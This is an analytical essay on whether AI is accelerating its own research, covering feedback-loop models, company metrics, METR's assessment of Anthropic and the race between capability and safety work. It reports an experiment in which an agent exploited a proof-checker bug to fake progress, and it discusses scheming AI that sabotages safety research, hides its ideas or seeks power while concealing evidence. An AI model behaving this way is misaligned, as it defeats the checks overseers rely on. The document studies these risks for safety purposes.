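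The largest entry comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. A brain has around 100 trillion connections but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about a billion pieces in 30 years. The rule calls for about 20 pieces per parameter, or roughly two million times as many as the brain gets. If the rule held for brains, a smaller brain with more data could learn as much with about a thirty-thousandth of the computation. But nobody knows whether it does, and the rate of one piece of data per second is arbitrary.

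Most of the other entries are guesses too, and the top of the final range is ten billion times the bottom. The gains would also be far larger than any on record. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a 100-fold increase over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Acceleration ends once software has covered a share of 1 − 1/r of the distance to that limit, measured in doublings, where r is the starting value. That is a sixth of the distance if r starts at 1.2, and half if it starts at 2. They warn that the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because further gains require huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

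Progress could also stall at a lower ceiling. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than the best possible AI on the same hardware, and that training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Burtsev notes that a new approach could raise the ceiling and restart acceleration after a stall.

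### Spurts and narrow gains

Acceleration may stop sooner if AI can improve only some of the algorithms that matter. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, whose compute use adds up to the total. Suppose each uses half the compute and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process nine times as efficient cuts total compute to 56 percent of what it was, so the whole system is 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second process needed no compute at all, the system would be only twice as efficient.

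At the start, a 1 percent improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. After the ninefold gain, the same improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.1 percent. Feedback that was strong enough to produce acceleration at first can therefore become too weak to sustain it, which ends the growth spurt unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

A low ceiling on a single algorithm has the same effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of its capacity, research can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves most. If the gains are mainly in algorithms with low ceilings,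 a rapid acceleration would be a poor basis for predicting the following year's progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration could last but stay confined to the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. Suppose a 1 percent rise in software efficiency raises the pace of further software progress by 1.2 percent, so software progress accelerates. If the same rise also weakens the effect of software on broad ability by 0.3 percent, the figure for broad ability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below one, so broad ability improves more and more slowly in percentage terms. This could happen if other practical skills need data that better algorithms can't supply.

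The split would be less clear in practice. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming, where results are also easy to check. It could later spread to other work.

Some common measures of AI ability would exaggerate a narrow acceleration. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the error rate on a set of tasks falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the system completes an average of 1,000 tasks per error instead of 100. If the error rate falls to zero, the average becomes infinite, although the system has only become perfect at those tasks. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, could also go to infinity while the system still lacked creativity or needed far more examples than a person to learn something new.

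### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues study the progression from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence, where these limits would matter most. They define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They set an unusually high bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An AI that beats every individual expert could still fall short of this standard.

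They describe four paths from one to the other, which could all operate at once:

- **Scaling:** developers keep adding computing power and data.
- **New approaches:** researchers replace or substantially change today's neural networks and training methods.
- **Collectives:** many human-level systems work together and achieve more than any of them could alone.
- **Recursive improvement:** AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

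If individual systems stop improving, progress might still come from many copies working together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as hardware improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. If this continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every one they run today. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a huge group of near-identical systems would be much smarter than its members.

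The study lists seven obstacles. Several are familiar, including a shortage of good data, the cost of chips and energy, the limits of neural networks, research that gets harder, and deliberate slowdown by governments or the public.

Genewein and colleagues think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle to acceleration. Keeping up Moore's law came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, but an AI company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year of growth in effective compute. This comparison understates the obstacle. If effort in AI research has been tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, an 18-fold increase covers less than three years of that growth. The artificial workforce would have to keep growing just as fast after that.

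Another obstacle is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis by Alexander Lerchner, one of the study's authors. Today's models learn mostly from concepts people have already worked out, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. According to the study, a modern model trained only on science from before Newton would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If AI has to discover new concepts from observations of the physical world, progress could slow to the speed of laboratory experiments.

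This is a thought experiment, and the evidence so far doesn't settle it. The study mentions recent mathematical results by AI, including OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. These results show that AI can prove things people haven't, but mathematicians had already defined the concepts and the questions. The barrier might also matter less for improving AI software than for physics, because software researchers can run their experiments on computers.

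The last obstacle, the evaluation problem, applies directly to AI research. A system that improves itself needs a way to tell whether each change was an improvement, and people can't judge superhuman work quickly enough, if at all. Automatic tests are fast, but strong systems find their flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A research loop that relied on such a checker would have recorded rapid progress when there was none.

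Goals that are harder to cheat on, such as making real scientific discoveries, give feedback only rarely. If a company needs a year to find out whether a new system is really better, each round of reliable improvement takes at least a year, even if training takes a day.

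## How strongly current AI speeds up AI research

AI companies publish striking figures on how much AI helps their own research, but the figures measure different things. For example, an engineer with an AI assistant might produce eight times as much code and finish a typical task four times as fast. The engineer's team might still do only one and a half times as much research, because it also has to wait for experiments and choose what to try next. The company's models might improve only 1.3 times as fast, because teams duplicate one another's work and part of the improvement comes from larger training runs. Code output and task speed are the easiest to measure, but the feedback loop depends on how much research the whole company does and how fast its models improve.

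### More code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI system, wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. If Claude took over typing that engineers used to do quickly, its large share of the code would save them little time. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the additional code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but the company didn't save that time, since it would probably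 never have given anyone the job.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to use the eightfold increase in code to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers, but his assumptions are ones that others at METR reject. The estimate is difficult partly because engineers are probably writing more code for each piece of research than they used to. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would allow an eightfold rise only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of an engineer's time, and it probably took less. Engineers may be testing many more ideas without finding good ones much more often.

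The hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models is even harder to interpret, because it measures an input to research rather than research output, and the share may have started close to zero.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from the company's data that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Six months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Anthropic used its own models to make the index's ratings. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the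 rest, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

### Single tasks

In the best-known controlled study of AI and programming, a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time. The trial used models from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much current AI speeds up programming, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the speedup.

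Since then, AI has become much better at tasks with a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting speedups in real training runs because, as Anthropic warns, the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

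AI performance varies much more across other parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the system cards that companies publish with their models shows that the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few of the complex debugging problems. Judges in a study by Si and co-authors (2025) rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at fully autonomous research and found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

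Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a wrong turn, then showed various models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases and that of Mythos Preview in 64 percent.

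Anthropic selected moments when the researcher's choice had left room for improvement, which made the human easy to beat. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test shows that newer models would have avoided more of the researchers' mistakes, but not that they have better research judgement than the company's staff.

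OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Agents that need occasional help can still save a company a lot of time, but helping them takes some of a researcher's attention, which limits how many agents one researcher can usefully supervise.

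### What researchers report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview allowed about four times as much output as working without AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

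In a METR survey from May 2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, other technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, less than Anthropic's staff report. Anthropic's staff have better models and more computing power, so a larger gain is plausible, but their estimates may also be biased because they work for the company that makes the product.

METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and how the company framed them, and noted that people are badly calibrated on such questions. METR also considers the October figure very weak evidence. It came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered with little effort.

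Even accurate answers would describe individual researchers, whereas the feedback loop depends on the whole research effort, which also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share reflects labour's contribution, and compute can partly replace scarce labour (σ = 1), research effort is multiplied by only the cube root of the researchers' uplift.

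| Uplift of the researchers | Research effort if labour's share is one third | Research effort if labour's share is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |

If compute is harder to replace, the gain is even smaller. With σ = 0.5 and a labour share of one third, a company whose researchers feel 12 times as productive could be doing only 1.4 times as much research.

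### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence about the pace of progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that led forecasters to bring their dates forward. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and software efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents over time. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

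METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It is much less sure how much of the acceleration comes from AI, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than contributing on its own.

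Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the scores, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The drop could mean that Anthropic accelerated more than its rivals, or that it was partly catching up with them.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). With released models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept growing at the old rate, which would give no reason to expect faster progress next year. Mowshowitz points out that this explanation no longer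 works once the unreleased models are included.

Counting more models can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't, if an analyst measures progress from one record score to the next. Epoch AI has dealt with this by drawing a line between successive records, so that a company doesn't appear to progress faster just because it releases models more often.

METR lists other possible errors. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast by comparison. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the conclusion.

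Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

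An earlier disagreement shows how much the wording of an uncertain estimate can matter. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

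METR's evidence is better than anything previously public, and it makes a substantial acceleration at Anthropic likely. But it covers only one company, and the estimates depend so much on the method that a doubling is hard to distinguish from a 40 percent increase.

### The 15 percent threshold

Faster progress is not necessarily self-sustaining. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation of whether the feedback was strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

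returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

They set the returns to research, r, at 1 because they assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The last number, about 6.5, comes from comparing the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. It means that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). This conversion assumes that better software is equivalent to more training compute, which may not hold if better algorithms help large models more than small ones.

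If r is 1, research effort must double each time software doubles for progress to keep its pace. The feedback can sustain that pace on its own if those 4.5 points of added capability at least double research effort, which requires each point to add about 15 percent (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

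Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming agent, Claude Code. Studies had not then shown conclusively that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

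The strength of the whole loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Each doubling of software raises research effort by roughly half, but research effort would have to double for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback is getting stronger. In a METR note, the two of them who work there describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

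### How easily the answer changes

The fourfold uplift applies to people's own output, but the condition depends on the effect on all research effort, including the part that relies on compute. If labour contributes a third, the 9 percent becomes about 3 percent, far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the effect on total research is smaller than the uplift on human tasks, but don't correct for this in their calculation.

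Under a different estimate, software efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort still triples. That would make r 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent estimate would be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

An average over 16 points also does not show any recent increase. If early models gave no uplift and the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 17 percent.

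| Assumptions | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Labour contributes one third | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Tenfold software progress, labour one third | 7% | 3% | 0.39 |
| All uplift came in the last eight points | 15% | 17% | 1.1 |
| Uplift in the last eight points, labour one third | 15% | 6% | 0.38 |

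The loop exceeds one only in the rows that apply the researchers' own uplift to all research. The correction for labour's share is hard to avoid, since compute clearly contributes something, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. The loop is therefore more likely to be below one for the period the calculation covers.

The tenfold rate also fits poorly with the other numbers. The 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 took roughly 16 months to open. If software had improved tenfold a year and each gain had the assumed effect on capability, software would have added about 20 points, even without larger training runs. Either Anthropic's software improved more slowly or each gain adds fewer points. Lowering the assumed effect from 6.5 to 5.2 points makes software account for all 16 points and returns the threshold to the original estimate of about 9 percent.

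Cunningham and colleagues suggest another method, which doesn't rely on staff opinions. It takes the percentage increase in the number of AI agents that would be as useful as making the existing ones one ECI point better, and multiplies it by the share of the research budget spent on running agents. Estimates from 2023 imply that one point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more agents. Each point could therefore reach the 15 percent threshold only if running agents took up at least half of the research budget. If it took up a tenth, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent.

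No AI company publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, but OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests it is rising fast. The loop would get stronger as the share grew, even if each new model improved on the last by the same amount.

Staff reports from October could also indicate a stronger effect, since the staff's estimate doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the two models are less than 4.5 ECI points apart, this increase exceeds 15 percent per point. With labour at one third, they would have to be less than 1.5 points apart. The polls are too unreliable to be strong evidence, but a calculation that uses only the average since early 2025 could fail to show when the loop passes one.

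These uncertainties are too large for the calculation to show how close AI research is to the threshold. Some conclusions are still more likely than others, but a company could move from well below the threshold to above it without outsiders being able to tell from published data.

A feedback loop with a strength below one can also speed up progress a lot while companies keep adding people and chips. In this model, once growth has settled, feedback multiplies the rate of software progress by 1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop). A strength of 0.19 raises the rate by about a quarter, 0.5 doubles it, and 0.56 makes it 2.3 times as high. METR's finding that the rate of progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop too weak to sustain the acceleration by itself. With such a loop, progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

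### Forecasts of acceleration

In August 2025, METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small study in which experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) estimated the chance that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

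ECI scores rise roughly in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so METR's later estimate for Anthropic corresponds to growth about 1.9 times as fast. The threefold acceleration hasn't happened, but Anthropic may have gone a good part of the way towards it within 14 months of the study. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

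Some forecasts are about automation rather than speed. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without self-sustaining acceleration, and progress could become three times as fast while people still direct the research.

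Both companies have a commercial interest in sounding close to success. Their forecasts deserve attention mainly because the companies have access to unpublished data, but outsiders cannot check whether that data supports the forecasts.

### What companies could measure and publish

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could make and share. Several of them would replace a guess in the 15 percent calculation.

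| Measurement | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast software efficiency is growing |
| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI agents | How fast research effort is growing, and how much AI labour contributes |
| Total research spending, adjusted for changing prices | The growth of research effort, by a separate method |
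| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's direct contribution to progress |
| Results per dollar from agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems | Where agents can replace people, and where their returns run out |

The price adjustment is necessary because the price of compute falls every year while wages don't. A company that doubles its spending on chips may get far more than twice the compute.

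Cunningham and colleagues find the effect of capability on research effort the hardest number to estimate. A company could measure it by randomly assigning its newest model to some teams and an older one to others, then comparing how much research they complete. At the 15 percent threshold, a gap of five ECI points between the models would slightly more than double research effort, which should be detectable even with a modest number of teams. The experiment would have to run long enough to count finished research rather than code, and teams would have to work under their normal compute limits.

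If AI made more of a company's important research decisions, that could mean the models had become more reliable or that staff had stopped checking them. A rise in defects in AI-produced research over the same period would suggest that staff had stopped checking.

METR's access shows that Anthropic already records much of what such a list requires, including software efficiency, spending on agents and the contributions of individual staff. The main obstacle is disclosure. McCandlish's worry about helping competitors is reasonable for descriptions of which methods worked, but much less so for the share of a budget spent on running agents. Companies could give the most sensitive figures to outside auditors and publish the totals. Anthropic said in November that it would, within weeks, release its own analysis of the pace of its progress.

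## Whether safety work could keep pace

With better measurements, outsiders would know how fast AI is improving. The danger of that speed depends on how quickly people learn to make the new systems safe. Much of this safety work is alignment research, which is aimed at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The rest includes developing ways to monitor and contain systems that might have other goals.

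Once AI research is fully automated, safety work keeps pace only if researchers can develop and check the safety measures that superintelligence requires before AI reaches superintelligence. If they can't, a company could have a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control.

Capability research is more likely to outpace safety research if returns to research are high, limited computing power does little to slow research, and each round of improvement is short. The limits of software also have to be distant, because otherwise progress on existing chips might stop short of superintelligence. The outcome also depends on how much safety work researchers have done by the time self-improvement begins, and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research.

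### A worked example

Suppose superintelligence requires as much progress as five years of human research would bring, and automation makes research ten times as fast. Superintelligence then arrives after six months. Suppose also that the safety measures need only two years of work, but automation can't speed up six months of it. Researchers might have to watch how a system behaves over months of real use, for example, or wait for a regulator's decision. The other 18 months of work shrink to 1.8 months, so the safety work takes 7.8 months. It finishes almost eight weeks after superintelligence arrives, even though it required less than half as much work.

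The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Superintelligence arrives after | Safety work takes | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 months | 7.8 months | Capability |
| Two-month delay to capability research | 8 months | 7.8 months | Safety |
| Two months of the slow safety work done beforehand | 6 months | 5.8 months | Safety |
| Two months of the other safety work done beforehand | 6 months | 7.6 months | Capability |
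| AI makes safety research only 5 times as fast | 6 months | 9.6 months | Capability |
| All research 5 times as fast | 12 months | 9.6 months | Safety |
| All research 20 times as fast | 3 months | 6.9 months | Capability |

A two-month delay is enough for safety work to finish first, provided that it continues in the meantime. Starting safety work early can also achieve this, but only if researchers begin with the work that can't be sped up. Doing two months of that work in advance saves two months later, while doing two months of other work saves only six days because AI would have done it quickly.

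With these amounts, the safety work is finished first unless research becomes more than seven times as fast. The example also assumes a constant speed. If the feedback loop kept speeding up research, superintelligence would arrive even sooner.

The amounts are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The safety work could be much more than two years of work, and it may be hard to tell when it is complete. A company can see capability rise in its test scores, but a system that passes every safety test may still have a flaw.

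Every new system on the way to superintelligence needs checking, and waiting for the check puts a company further behind its rivals as AI speeds up the work, which is when caution matters most. Suppose a company takes six months to build a system and three months to check it, and one month of the check can't be shortened. If it waits for the check before building the next system, each round takes nine months instead of six. Once AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast, building takes 18 days and checking takes 36. The company then takes three times as long per round as a rival that doesn't wait, up from one and a half times.

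### Using AI for safety research

Optimists mainly answer that the AI that speeds up capability research can also do safety research, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "AI for AI safety". He is most frightened by the possibility that huge amounts of fast AI labour will go into capability research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he therefore sets an intermediate goal of an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

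An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research itself, so building a weaker system that can do the research is at most as hard, and probably much easier. People might manage the easier task without being able to manage the harder one directly. Carlsmith points out that nobody expects capability researchers to build superintelligence without first automating their own work either.

He also thinks someone will probably have an AI that can do expert alignment research before any loss of control, because an AI capable of escaping human control would probably be good enough to do that research. The difficulty would be getting it to do the work safely and having enough time to use the results.

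Anthropic published a small test of automated alignment research in April 2026. Agents based on Claude worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People will face a version of this problem if they have to judge the work of AI smarter than they are. The experiment measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80 percent, a method that reached 70 percent would close half the gap.

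Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 percent. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings, using about $18,000 of computing power over 800 hours of combined work. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had perhaps ten times as much working time. The result is still useful, because a company can run many agents at once for about $22 an hour each, but it doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher than a person, hour for hour.

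The experiment's more serious limits are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies release. The agents were very good at raising a score that people had already decided was worth raising, but this doesn't show whether they could have recognised an important safety problem or noticed that the score was misleading.

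### Research that is hard to check

Carlsmith expects research to be harder to automate when it is harder for people to check. A task with one clear score, like Anthropic's, is the easiest to automate. Experimental science is harder because someone has to interpret the results, but people can test an interpretation by its predictions, and scientists have a good record of reaching agreement. Conceptual research is the hardest. It includes working out how a system that doesn't exist yet might go wrong, or whether an overall safety strategy makes sense. People can check it only by thinking and arguing, as in philosophy, where disagreements can last for centuries.

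Capability research relies heavily on clear scores, while some alignment research is conceptual, so AI may speed up capability research more. Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that capability work can also be hard to check. For example, companies trying to automate programming have strong commercial reasons to stop models from cheating on coding tests. The same fixes would help safety research, but he adds that they might come too late in an intelligence explosion to be of much use.

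Carlsmith proposes starting with the alignment research that people can test by experiment. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking AI, such as examining what happens inside a model or having other AIs look for faults in its work. People could then use the best methods to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a good automated alignment researcher won't require major conceptual advances.

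The plan seems reasonable, but its steps have to happen in order. Researchers need to automate the experimental work, use it to improve the checks, and only then hand over the rest. Even if AI does each step quickly, people have to decide between steps whether the results are good enough, so the sequence includes a lot of time that nobody can shorten.

It is also unclear whether safety research has a feedback loop as strong as the one in capability research. A better training method can produce a better AI researcher, which can then find the next training method, whereas a better safety test doesn't make an AI any better at designing safety tests. A better test could let people trust AI with more of the research, but that feedback would be only as fast as people's willingness to extend their trust.

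Carlsmith suggests that automated research could continue while people review the results, and that they would step in only when they found a problem. The risk is that they fall further and further behind. At Anthropic, AI now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. The company also uses Claude to review code. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. People had missed those bugs, so this is a useful additional check, but about two thirds would still have got through.

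### When the researcher can't be trusted

Unlike a software bug, an AI with goals of its own might try to avoid detection if it expected people to correct or replace it. AI safety researchers call this scheming. A scheming AI could sabotage the safety research it was supposed to do, or hold back its best ideas. People who relied on its reports would then feel reassured when they should be worried.

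In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. He found it plausible that the first good automated alignment researchers wouldn't be scheming either, especially if they arrived soon and resembled those models. If they were scheming, he thought the first response should be to look for a different plan. As a temporary measure, people could perhaps still use a scheming AI for research they can check very thoroughly, while preventing it from doing harm in other ways.

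Self-improvement makes undetected misalignment more serious. Ord points out that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. The damage could also be unintended. Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could grow more frequent over successive generations while people understand it less and less. It also says that well-aligned models might find safety methods that people haven't thought of or, if they can't, stop the process themselves. In its account of full self-improvement, Anthropic is least certain about how alignment would turn out.

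Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has become much more worried about how soon this could happen. He had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees the company's safety practices.

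Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) warns that the six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer. He believes this would produce superintelligence. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide the evidence. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. In his view, an intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and quickly make failure more damaging.

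Christiano puts the overall risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6 percent a year in the second and third years, about one and a half times the first-year risk. He says the numbers are his personal beliefs and don't come from a model, so they are best read as a measure of how worried he is. They also leave a large chance that things go well, at least for the next three years.

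### Institutions at human speed

Even if AI did safety research as fast as capability research, people would still have to act on the results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, illustrates the problem with a scenario in which the past century's events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

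Faster technological progress would cause trouble only because some things, such as human thinking and meetings, would stay slow. A tenfold acceleration would leave people as little time to keep up as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help them use that time better, but somebody would still have to understand the advice and agree to follow it.

Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. He includes technical safety research among the slower processes, along with deliberation inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening. His view is plausible for deliberation and public understanding, where the delays are easy to see. It is much less certain for technical safety research, whose pace depends on how much of the work people can test by experiment and how far they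 can trust the AI that does it.

### Safety work before full automation

Developers can improve their chances of keeping pace, without slowing AI development, by doing more safety work early. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* that speeding up useful AI applications often doesn't require anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying dangerous capabilities may require a consensus. For example, researchers could already assemble the data needed to train automated alignment researchers. Carlsmith also considers this data a possible bottleneck, since alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of good work.

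One objection is that any useful application of AI could also speed up AI progress in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers that some applications, such as tools for negotiation, have little to do with core AI research. That answer is weaker for automated alignment research. An AI that can reliably design and interpret alignment experiments could probably do the same with capability experiments, and a company would be tempted to use it for both.

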